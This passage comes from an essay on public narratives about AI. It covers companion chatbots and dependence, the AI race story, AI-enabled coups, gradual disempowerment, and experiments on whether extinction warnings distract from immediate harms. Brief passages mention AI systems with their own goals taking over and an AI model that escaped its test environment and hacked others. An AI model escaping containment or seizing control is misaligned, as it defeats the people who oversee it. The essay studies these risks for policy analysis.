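Earlier studies disagree as well. Reani and colleagues describe one by Cohn and others in which people who saw a language model as more human thought its information was more accurate and its possible errors less risky. In another, by Aubel and others, a banking assistant's appearance affected perceived risk, but that risk did not simply fall as the assistant became more human-like. *Humanizing Machines* (2025), a review, concludes that emotional language and the word "I" lower perceived risk, but that users react more angrily when such a system fails them. Studies of privacy also disagree. *The Influence of Anthropomorphic Cues on Patients’ Perceived Anthropomorphism* cites one in which a human-like shopping chatbot caused fewer privacy concerns and another in which human-like assistants caused more, perhaps because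 confiding in something like a person makes people wonder who it will tell.

Evidence that human-like design increases use is easier to find. According to *The effects of anthropomorphism and multimodal biometric authentication on the user experience*, people were more likely to adopt a voice assistant with human-like traits, largely because the traits changed how easy, useful and secure they thought it was. Ease and usefulness are ordinary reasons for liking a product.

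There is also little sign that friendliness towards one chatbot spreads to AI in general. Ho and colleagues had 52 students in Singapore chat with ChatGPT as a friend for five days and keep a journal for another five. After chatting, the students thought the technology more empathetic and lifelike, but their general attitudes to AI were no more favourable than after journaling. The study was small and short, so it could have missed a modest change.

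More seriously, these experiments did not cover the risks that worry critics of the companion image. Investors already know they can lose money, so asking them about financial risk does not test whether a friendly design stops people from thinking of a danger. A better experiment would give people either a warm or a plain chatbot for a month, then ask them what could go wrong with using it, without suggesting answers. If users of the warm chatbot mentioned reliance or the company's interests less often, the design would be hiding those risks. If both groups mentioned them equally often but the warm chatbot's users used it more, the design would be attractive without being deceptive.

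### Users who know the risk

Many users of AI companions are aware of the drawbacks. Chiu and Foote interviewed 15 users, mostly of Replika, and found that they were open with the chatbot but held some things back because a company could see the conversations. One said he shared secrets, but only of "medium range". *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed users about their experiences. One called the chatbot "an unhealthy coping mechanism for loneliness", and another said that depending on it made it harder to seek help from friends, family or professionals. Lawsuits over the deaths of young users have also made the danger harder to overlook.

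But people who describe their own dependence often noticed it only after they had become dependent. Their testimony shows that the companion image does not hide the problem forever, but not whether it hid the problem when they started. Chiu and Foote's participants also knew about data collection, but many felt powerless over what the company did with their information. The chatbot's human-like manner sometimes led them to say more than they had intended.

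The distinction affects what a government should do. If users don't realise that a companion can make them dependent, a warning could help. If they know and carry on because the product is hard to resist, a warning will achieve little, and rules on how companies design companions would be more useful.

For other users, the benefits of an AI companion may justify some dependence. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which AI companions reduced loneliness or helped people feel heard. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of active users, found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness. It also identifies a group of "Fulfilled Dependent Users", who scored high on problematic use, though the name suggests they were not miserable. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on capabilities and risks, lists relief from loneliness and depression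 among the possible benefits of companions, and emotional dependence and self-harm among the dangers. It describes the risks as underexplored and likely to vary between groups of users.

Kirk and colleagues' results make lasting benefits look doubtful for the average person. Warm versions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but the improvement shrank over the month. But the average covers people with very different lives. A man who cancels dinner with friends to talk to a chatbot has lost something, whereas a housebound widow with nobody to call may have gained some conversation at no loss. She might know that a company owns her companion, that it could change or disappear, and that she would miss it badly, and still decide it is worth having.

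## The case that progress stories hide concentrated power and foreclose choices

Critics of the progress imaginary argue that people who picture AI as beneficial and unstoppable stop seeing that somebody has to choose whether a government office hands its decisions to AI, who owns the system, and who keeps the power to overrule it. People have much less say over these choices than over their AI companions, which they can delete if they dislike them.

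Suppose officials propose software that would decide claims for disability benefit. The minister could ask whether to use it at all, who should control it and how soon it could start. If she believes that AI will eventually run every benefits office, asking whether to use it seems pointless and control seems like a detail to settle later, which leaves only the timetable to discuss. If she also believes that her country is in a race, a colleague's suggestion of a year-long trial seems to her like letting a rival country get ahead.

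A person can believe that AI is inevitable without believing that its development is a race, or the reverse. Ageing is inevitable but isn't a competition, and a country can decline to enter a race. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) claims that common narratives in general "shape the space for negotiating technology". Testing that claim requires finding out which options governments stopped considering.

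### Inevitability

Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, compared official AI strategies that China, the United States, France and Germany published between 2017 and 2021, and found much the same argument in all of them. The strategies present AI as either a break with history or the next industrial revolution, and in both cases as something that happens to a society. Governments then warn that rivals are already moving, as in a German strategy's line that in digitalisation "the fast beat the slow". National leaders also offer to steer a force they have described as beyond anyone's control, which Bareis and Katzenbach call somewhat inconsistent. They also argue that such promises can trap governments, which find it hard to back out once they have staked money and their reputation on AI.

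However, the four governments did not all want the same thing from AI. China's planners wanted it to help maintain social order, the Trump administration wanted free markets and patriotic industry, and France and Germany stressed ethics and human welfare. Belief in inevitability evidently left them free to choose what AI was for. It also did not stop the European Union, to which France and Germany belong, from passing the AI Act, which imposes stricter duties on high-risk systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe a study by Bakiner that examined 302 responses to the draft law and found open disagreement about how far the law can or should steer technology.

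Some options may still have been left out. In the 2019 HIIG interview *I miss imaginaries that spell out ideas of AI*, Katzenbach regretted the lack of visions of AI as a public good, although he and Bareis found something close to one in the French strategy. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on national AI policy, accepts that strategies make some risks more visible than others, and says researchers need more evidence on how governments carry out these strategies and whether the public can challenge them.

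The progress imaginary may not be the only one that closes off choices. Oldenburg and Papyshev found what they call determinism in all three texts they compared. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute treats catastrophe as almost certain unless governments create a global "off switch" for AI development. Andreessen expects technology and free markets to bring prosperity unless governments interfere. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the harms of existing systems, expects AI to entrench inequality unless communities gain more control over research.

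Each of these forecasts says what will happen unless people act, so "determinism" is an odd name for them. A doctor who tells a patient that he will die without an operation still leaves him a choice. Oldenburg and Papyshev make a better point when they say that each text presents one remedy as the only one. But this fits the third text badly, since it defends people's right to refuse harmful technology and calls on them to work out alternatives together. The single text used for each group was also a manifesto of sorts, and people who write manifestos seldom dwell on second-best options. A different kind of document, such as a regulator's annual report, might have sounded less certain.

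### The race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the story of an AI race from an actual race. They accepted that the story reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a limited pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But they warned that either the story or a real race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety, and could make conflict more likely.

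A story can have this effect even if it is false. Two laboratories that are in no hurry may each plan a month of safety tests. If each then comes to believe that the other will skip its tests, both may hurry and skip their own.

Hurrying may also be a mistake for the country that does it. As AI Impacts, a blog about the future of AI, points out, many people can be building AI very fast without being in a situation where speed is the best selfish strategy. Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose that a country values being first at 100 points and everything else at 0. If it goes carefully, it has a 5% chance of causing a disaster that ruins everyone, and otherwise a 50% chance of being first. If it hurries, its chance of being first without a disaster rises to 80%, but the risk of disaster rises to 50%. On average it can expect:

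- Careful: 0.95 × 0.50 × 100 = 47.5 points
- Hurried: 0.50 × 0.80 × 100 = 40 points

A purely selfish country should therefore go carefully. If hurrying raised the risk of disaster only to 10%, the second figure would be 72 and the country should hurry. Whether the race is worth running depends on how dangerous hurrying is, and a politician who takes the race for granted has no reason to ask about that danger.

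Whether China is racing at all is also disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as now saying that the story of a Chinese-American race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives evidence for this view, but it is not an independent source because it draws on a forthcoming paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. According to the article, China's most comprehensive AI plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through ordinary industries. The article adds that the Chinese government has not moved to centralise the country's computing power, as a state project to build AGI would require.

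On the other hand, the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they want to build AGI. The 2017 Chinese plan that Bareis and Katzenbach read also called AI "a new focus of international competition". So China is clearly competing, though perhaps not for superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that China may feel compelled to join that race if the story takes hold, and contributors to an essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) share the worry. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports their view that the framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling.

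### Power that somebody takes

Critics of progress stories say that these stories hide two ways in which most people could lose power. The first is that a small group could use AI to take over a country, as *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson et al., 2025) warns. A coup today needs the cooperation of soldiers, police officers and civil servants, and it may fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems that did their jobs and obeyed one person would remove that obstacle.

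A commenter on the post that announced the work thinks a human coup would make it easier for AI systems with goals of their own to take over, because someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it and could not easily use other people to keep it in check.

Talk of a race can make it seem prudent to take steps that would also help someone stage a coup. A government that wants to beat China has a reason to give its most capable AI to the armed forces, keep it secret and rely on a few large companies. These steps don't require bad intentions, but they would leave a small number of people in control of systems that outsiders could not inspect.

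People who describe AI development as a race do notice concentrated power, but they worry about China having it. Transformer quotes Andreessen's view that the greatest risk of AI is China achieving global dominance. It also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. These fears are reasonable, and a coup in Washington would hardly be worse than worldwide rule by the Chinese Communist Party. The complaint should therefore be that progress stories draw attention to a foreign government and away from a president or company director at home, not that they hide concentrated power altogether. Governance documents also seldom mention concentrated power.

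### Power that nobody takes

In the other scenario, nobody plans to take control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive and reasonably cooperative. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to listen to them. It would have less reason if it were funded by taxes on AI companies' profits, even if no official wished the voters harm.

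People also help decide what the economy produces by spending the money they earn from work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI did most of the work, households would have less money and so less influence over what the economy produces. A company that kept people in charge might be too slow to compete. Companies that gained from replacing workers could use their new wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make it easier to replace more workers.

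People might not notice they were losing influence because they were getting richer. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, the economy grows and people may live comfortably on investments or a basic income, while AI makes more and more decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities in a country that looks wealthy. The progress imaginary would be a poor guide to either, because economic growth, its usual sign of success, would continue in both cases.

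Kulveit and colleagues reason from incentives and do not claim that this has already happened. They argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, whereas AI may compete with people in nearly all mental work. This is their answer to sceptics who might take the steady share of income going to labour as a sign that people always find new work when machines take over the old. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios and points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI, an assumption also central to the progress imaginary.

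Kulveit and colleagues raise a more awkward problem for critics, because they expect people who resist the pressure to automate to lose out to people who don't. If they are right, the competition is real, and critics who rely on this scenario can't dismiss every race as a story made up by companies. Politicians who want to win the AI race usually call for more speed, but these critics can still argue that competitors should agree on limits when the competition harms all of them.

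### Safety, security and opportunity in 2025

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias. "Security" suggests criminals and hostile states, so the new name fits a story about human threats better than one about progress. This counts against reading the change as a sign that enthusiasm for progress had pushed safety aside, as a critic might.

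The institute also continued to work on loss of control. Oldenburg and Papyshev list it among the institute's subjects, along with deceptive models, misuse, the resilience of society and, despite the government's announcement, bias. If the change drew attention away from any risk, that risk was most likely discrimination. To show that the change also hid power concentration, critics would need evidence that the institute had planned to study it under its old name.

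The American case fits the argument better. In the same month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. That summer the government published an AI Action Plan whose first line, as Transformer quotes it, says the country "is in a race to achieve global dominance". The plan called for removing regulatory barriers, discouraging states from making their own AI rules and speeding up government purchases of AI.

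According to Lawfare, the plan compared this race with the space race, which implies that it has a finish line as obvious as the Moon. Lawfare accepts that an American lead in AI has some benefits, but objects that talk of a race turns them into absolute requirements and excuses politicians from weighing costs and benefits as they would for any other technology. *Against the new space race* also criticizes the comparison, in part because it puts pressure on governments to regulate less.

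*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the result a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which officials and AI companies cite national security as a reason to give up rules. For example, when Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", he said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style regulation. He treated regulation as a handicap without asking what it might prevent, which is close to what critics of the progress imaginary predict.

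The story may have narrowed choices in China as well. Transformer reports that at a meeting in Shanghai shortly after the Action Plan appeared, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. That is one person's remark, but it shows how a race could reinforce itself, with each country's boasts weakening those who urge caution in the other. Cooperation remained possible, however. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed that month to a dialogue on AI.

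### Cause or justification

Politicians may have told the story of a race because they had already chosen the policy. Transformer's history of American policy suggests that belief in a race did not determine what governments did. The Biden and Trump administrations both said that they were trying to beat China, but their policies differed. President Biden's administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and regulated AI at home through an executive order. President Trump revoked that order on his first day in office, and his advisers wanted to export American chips and software as widely as possible.

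The meaning of winning the AI race also changed. Influential people around Biden thought the winner would be the first country to build AGI. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, said that winning meant having the world run on American technology. The race story can be used to support either restricting chip sales or encouraging them, so it does not explain why a government chose one over the other.

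Companies have also used the rivalry with China to argue for opposing policies. Nvidia, which sells the chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology, while Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wants tighter export controls. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan and used the rivalry to argue for looser copyright rules for training data. According to *The New Yorker*, as cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a huge AGI project and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

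Economic interests explain some decisions less well. Restricting chip exports costs American companies sales, and Transformer traces the restrictions partly to officials and advisers who feared that the first country to build AGI would gain lasting dominance. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford. These people seem to have believed the story, and their belief may have changed policy. Ordinary military caution could also account for it, since a government can refuse to sell a rival useful equipment without believing in AGI. (Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for some of the think tanks involved.)

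A story used to justify a decision can also help cause it. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Suppose a company wants a law weakened because compliance would be expensive. If legislators would have rejected a request based on expense but accept one based on China, the story about China helped cause the result, even though the company's motive was money.

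The California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed shows how hard it is to tell whether such stories affect legislation. Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that Andreessen co-founded, paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". But Newsom's complaint that the bill overlooked smaller models had nothing to do with China. A researcher could compare state AI bills that had similar provisions and faced similar amounts of opposition lobbying, to see whether those that opponents linked to China failed more often. If they did not, the China story probably had little effect on whether the bills failed.

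### The cost of going without

Defenders of the progress imaginary can reply that frightening stories filter too, since they may draw attention to the harm AI does and hide the harm of going without it. Andreessen makes this case most forcefully in his manifesto, where he argues that slowing AI down will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. As Oldenburg and Papyshev observe, he presents optimism as a moral duty and treats worries about ethics or inequality as ideological or irrational.

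His argument about lives is better than his abuse of critics. Suppose that a diagnostic system would save 1,000 patients a year and kill 50 through its mistakes. The 50 can be identified, and some of their relatives will sue the hospital. If regulators delay the system by two years, 1,900 more people will die, but no family can know that the delay was to blame. Anyone who judges the system by the examples that come to mind will therefore think it more dangerous than it is. If fear works this way, the progress imaginary could correct a bias as well as create one.

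But this argument is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress is inevitable, because people who worry that regulation will deprive patients of a useful diagnostic system must think regulation can make a difference. They are arguing for one choice over another, which is what critics of the progress imaginary want politicians to do. They also leave open who should control the system. It would save the same 1,000 patients whether one company owned it or five, and whether or not a doctor could overrule it.

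The two sides do conflict when safety takes time. The loss from going two years without a useful system ends when the system arrives, while Kulveit and colleagues fear a permanent loss of human influence. That is a reason to accept some delay, but only if the delay makes the permanent loss less likely. A rule that kept the diagnostic system out of hospitals for two years but left the same few companies in charge of AI would lead to those 1,900 deaths without protecting anyone's influence.

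## Whether worry about one AI risk reduces worry about another

Some people complain that talk of extinction distracts the public from biased software, or that fear of China distracts it from concentrated power at home. Both complaints assume that worrying about one risk makes people worry less about another. Economists call two goods substitutes if people who buy more of one buy less of the other, like butter and margarine, and complements if they buy more of both, like printers and ink. Worries about AI could be either. A woman who reads that AI might wipe out humanity could stop thinking about the software that screens her job applications, or she could start to wonder what else AI might do to her.

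### The headline experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the most direct test. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. Study 1, in February, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their hypotheses, recording them in advance so that they could not choose convenient ones afterwards.

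Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with a short opening text. One group read only about existential risks, another only about immediate risks such as bias, and the third only about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ only in content.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits in up to three ways. They rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it (capability), how probable the outcome was within ten years (likelihood), and how significant it would be if it happened (impact). Hoes and Gilardi added the likelihood and impact questions after Study 1 because they realised that the capability question might conflate the two.

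The table shows how the ratings of people who read about existential risk differed from the control group's. P is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted figure corrects for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69, and three or four of those would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance alone.

| What people rated | Study and scale | Effect of doom headlines | P | Adjusted P |
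|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Existential risks: capability | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks: capability | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Immediate risks: capability | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
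| Immediate risks: capability | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks: impact | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks: impact | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. If worry about catastrophe reduced worry about immediate risks, the ratings of immediate risks should have fallen, but six of the seven estimates went up. Most of those increases are too small to distinguish from chance, so they are only weak evidence that one worry increases the other.

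The exception is the impact rating in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less. The adjusted P of 0.051 misses the usual 0.05 threshold too narrowly to justify ignoring the result. The same headlines seemed to make immediate harms look *more* likely. One possible explanation for the lower impact ratings is contrast. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity may rate the impact of a refused loan as 6 instead of 7 without caring any less about refused loans.

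### How much distraction the results rule out

Study 3 repeated the impact question with more people and found a small rise of 0.11 points. A result that is not statistically significant can still be compatible with a large effect if the study was imprecise, so it helps to work out the range of effects that fit the data. A P of 0.45 means that the estimate lies about 0.755 standard errors from zero. The standard error is therefore about 0.11 ÷ 0.755, or 0.146, and the approximate 95% interval is:

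0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.146 = −0.18 to +0.40

Study 3 rules out, by the usual standard, a fall of more than about 0.18 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The average would fall by that much if 18 in every 100 readers lowered their rating by one point and the rest kept theirs the same. The study could have missed a smaller fall. For likelihood, the same calculation gives a range of −0.18 to +0.32.

The fall in Study 2 was 0.42, well outside the interval from Study 3, and chance alone would not often produce such a large gap between two studies. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate risks, whereas everyone in Study 3 rated all of them. Either difference might help explain the gap. Weighting the two studies equally gives an effect of about −0.16, with zero still inside the margin of error.

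The results count against the strictest version of the finite pool of worry, in which each extra point of concern about extinction takes a point from another concern. On the ten-point capability scale in Study 3, concern about existential risk rose by 0.31. A one-for-one exchange with immediate risks would have lowered concern about them by the same amount, but the interval for that change runs from −0.11 to +0.39. A loss of one point for every three gained is still possible. The extra concern might also have displaced worries unrelated to AI, such as climate change, but that would not support the distraction hypothesis.

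### What five headlines cannot test

Participants in the control group read no headlines, but they had presumably heard of the Terminator and the extinction warnings of 2023. The experiments therefore measure the effect of a few more warnings on people who had already encountered many, and would miss any effect that both groups shared. Even so, participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated the immediate harms as more likely. That would be odd if the menace imaginary strongly influenced their judgement.

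A more serious problem is that the questions named the immediate risks, so they could not test whether doom headlines make those risks come to mind less easily. The experiments show only that the headlines do not make people dismiss immediate risks when asked about them. To test what comes to mind, researchers could ask an open question, such as "What could go wrong with AI?", before showing participants any list. The three ratings also did not measure how worried people felt.

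Another difficulty is that the control group read nothing about AI, so the doom group differed from it both in reading about extinction and in reading about AI at all. If any article about AI makes people think harder about what AI might do, that effect could hide a small amount of distraction. A control group that read neutral AI news, such as a story about an AI company moving its headquarters, would have separated the two effects.

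The title says that existential narratives "do not distract", but in a University of Zurich press release Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones. Freire and colleagues similarly think the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

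Nobody seems to have published an independent replication as of October 2026. One would be useful because the 2024 participants had not yet read about AI agents breaking into real companies, and a headline about losing control of AI may no longer seem remote to readers.

### Bad news about AI spreads

Other experiments show whether bad news about one aspect of AI affects opinions of the rest, although they were not designed to test the distraction hypothesis. In the clearest of these, reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed each of 2,142 Americans a positive text about AI and the environment, a negative one or no text. The negative text included the claim that AI's energy use rivals that of whole nations. Participants then rated the effects they expected AI to have on a scale from −100 to 100.

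The negative text lowered expectations for the environment by 29 points. It also lowered expectations for humanity in general by 10.5 points, although the text was about energy. Expectations for people's own lives and own work fell by nearly 6 points each, but those two results disappeared when the researchers left out statistical controls such as age and previous use of AI. The positive text raised expectations for the environment by 20.5 points but had no clear effect on the other three expectations. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the effects differed because the positive text described energy-saving technology in buildings, while the negative one described AI more generally.

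This looks more like one worry adding to another than replacing it, but "humanity in general" is vague. A participant might have moved the slider because she was thinking about the climate, which also affects humanity. The fall in expectations for work would be better evidence, since electricity use has no obvious connection to jobs, but that result did not hold up.

Longer texts can have larger effects. In a May 2024 experiment, published in *Science Communication* in 2025, Americans read a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the dangers of AI, while a control group read only a definition. The article on dangers lowered people's average expectations for jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, about twice as much as the article on benefits raised them. It also increased support for federal regulation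 by 0.2 points and made readers more inclined to think that science in general replaces old problems with new ones.

But the article covered much the same harms as the questions, so the experiment cannot show whether reading about one harm affects concern about another. The researchers also removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. They could not apply this filter to the control group, which had no article to read, so the groups were no longer strictly comparable.

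In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard event where Soares gave a talk based on his book with Yudkowsky and Kestin raised objections. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The average rose by 12 points among people who knew little about the subject, while none of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates. The audience had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers.

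Kestin and Soares did not ask about job loss or discrimination. A question on each would have shown whether people who became more afraid of extinction at the event also became less concerned about those risks. Campaigners who hold such events could easily add these questions.

### Which warning people prefer

Campaigners have mostly tested which warnings work best, rather than whether worry about one AI risk reduces worry about another. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four short messages about AI and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, so they had a practical interest in the answer.

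In a forced choice, a father who picks the message about children over the one about extinction may be afraid of both. But the result does make the distraction hypothesis harder to support, because a message has to hold people's attention before it can distract them from something else. Messages about extinction apparently don't hold attention well when they appear beside messages about jobs.

Warnings about different AI risks may work better when presented in sequence. In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal Americans, who used dials to record their reactions to messages as they listened. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), one narrative worked with both conservative and liberal men and women. It began with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children,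 went on to the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophes. A few focus groups are weak evidence, and Engagious was looking for a persuasive message, not testing whether worries compete. Still, listeners seem to have had no trouble following a story that connected these risks.

### People who worry about everything

In one survey, Americans who worried more about one AI risk also tended to worry more about others. *What concerns people about AI* describes the survey, in which Clearer Thinking asked about 16 concerns about AI in October 2025. Every pair of concerns was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48. A single underlying factor, something like a general level of concern about AI, accounted for about half of the variation in the answers.

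Hoes and Gilardi found that ratings of existential and immediate risks formed two separate factors, but these can still be correlated. People can see extinction and discrimination as different subjects and still tend to worry about both or neither, just as pupils who are good at French are often good at history.

However, the correlations do not refute the distraction hypothesis. Suppose that Ann rates her worry about both extinction and bias at 8 out of 10, and Bob rates both at 3. Each then watches a documentary about extinction and becomes more worried about extinction and less worried about bias, so Ann's ratings become 9 and 7, and Bob's become 4 and 2. Ann is still more worried than Bob about both risks, so the correlation across people stays positive even though the documentary distracted each of them. Some people also choose high numbers on every survey question, which would produce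 a positive correlation by itself. To find out whether one worry displaces another, researchers have to follow the same people over time, as Sisco and colleagues did during the pandemic, or run an experiment.

The correlations do count against the idea of two hostile publics, one afraid of robots and the other of biased software. Even on LessWrong, an online forum known for its concern about extinction from AI, most authors write about the full range of risks, according to *From Paperclips to Bombs*, an analysis of the forum's posts. After the release of ChatGPT, the forum's discussion moved towards more tangible dangers without splitting into camps. The professional campaigners who accuse one another of causing a distraction may be unusually divided.

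### Searches, grants and laws

Society as a whole could still shift its attention in ways a questionnaire would not detect. Swoboda and colleagues relied on indicators from Erich Grunewald, who in late 2023 looked for signs that the wave of extinction warnings that spring had hurt work on immediate harms. Grunewald worked in AI governance and said he was closer to the people worried about existential risk than to their critics.

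He started with Google searches. Searches for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright were more common after the warnings than before them. He then tried to separate the effect of the warnings from general excitement about AI. In his model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk reduced searches about copyright by 0.3 standard deviations and increased searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, by the same amount. Most of the other effects were close to zero. The model assumes that only general interest in AI influenced both kinds of search, which Grunewald admitted was false. For instance, a lawsuit by artists could lead people to look up copyright in a week when nobody was talking about extinction.

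Funding did not fall either. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after the warnings, it gave $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms. However, foundations often take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have predated the warnings.

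All of this shows that attention to immediate harms rose, but not that it rose as much as it would have without the talk of extinction. ChatGPT had made everything to do with AI more popular. If grants for work on discrimination tripled but would have quadrupled without that talk, a critic would be right to complain, even though Grunewald's figures would still show growth. The share of all spending on AI risks that went to these grants could also have fallen while the sums grew.

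Grunewald noted that members of Congress from both parties had introduced bills in 2023 on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy. (Introducing a bill takes little effort, and most never become law.) The Bletchley summit reassured him less, because three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, while the fourth covered democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness together. He counted this as some evidence of crowding out, though weaker than the contrary evidence from President Biden's executive order, which President Trump has since revoked.

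In a partial update to the search figures, Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low up to the autumn of 2025, even around the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. If so few people looked up extinction, the topic can hardly have taken up much of the public's curiosity. In May 2026, three years after the warnings, Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (2026) found that 86% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI misinformation, 82% about job loss and 81% about bias. Such widespread concern makes it unlikely that talk of extinction has made the public forget these risks, though a poll that names each risk could not detect whether people had begun to think of them less often without prompting.

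Some of the critics have changed their minds. When Hoes and Gilardi's article appeared, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for debunking exaggerated claims about AI, said he had realized more than a year earlier that he was wrong about distraction. He did not believe distraction had happened among campaigners and policymakers either, where he saw the two camps benefiting from each other's work despite their reluctance to cooperate.

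Where a risk is neglected, talk of extinction may not be the reason. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that AI researchers and companies overlook two immediate harms, addiction and the loss of skills, while putting more effort into others, such as discrimination and hate speech. One of its five connected explanations is that the law already covers discrimination and hate speech, so a company that ignores them risks fines or a ban. Another is that companies work on whatever makes their products more useful and trustworthy to customers. Neither explanation involves popular images of AI. *Brainrot* does not test its explanations, but the legal one could be tested. If a government made companies liable for addictive chatbots and research on addiction then grew quickly, while people kept talking about extinction as much as before, the missing law would have been the obstacle.

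## Whether films and pictures change what people believe about AI

Hoes and Gilardi's participants read headlines, but critics of popular images of AI complain mostly about films and pictures. A film lasts two hours, has characters viewers can care about and may stay in their memories for decades, so it might change beliefs that five headlines cannot. Almost everyone already knows the Terminator, so researchers have reminded people of films they have seen, shown them pictures or clips, asked how much science fiction they watch, and interviewed them about the future.

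### Killer robots

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, often call them "killer robots". Opponents accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to scare the public. If the accusation is right, people should dislike the weapons more when they hear them called "killer robots" than when they hear a technical name.

The political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans to test whether the name "killer robots" changes opinions of autonomous weapons, and reported the results on the blog Duck of Minerva. Half answered questions written in dry military language, and the other half answered questions about "lethal robots" and "killer robots". Most respondents opposed the weapons, and the two groups' answers were almost the same. With 500 people in each group, though, a survey cannot reliably distinguish a difference of less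 than about six percentage points from chance, so the name could have had a small effect.

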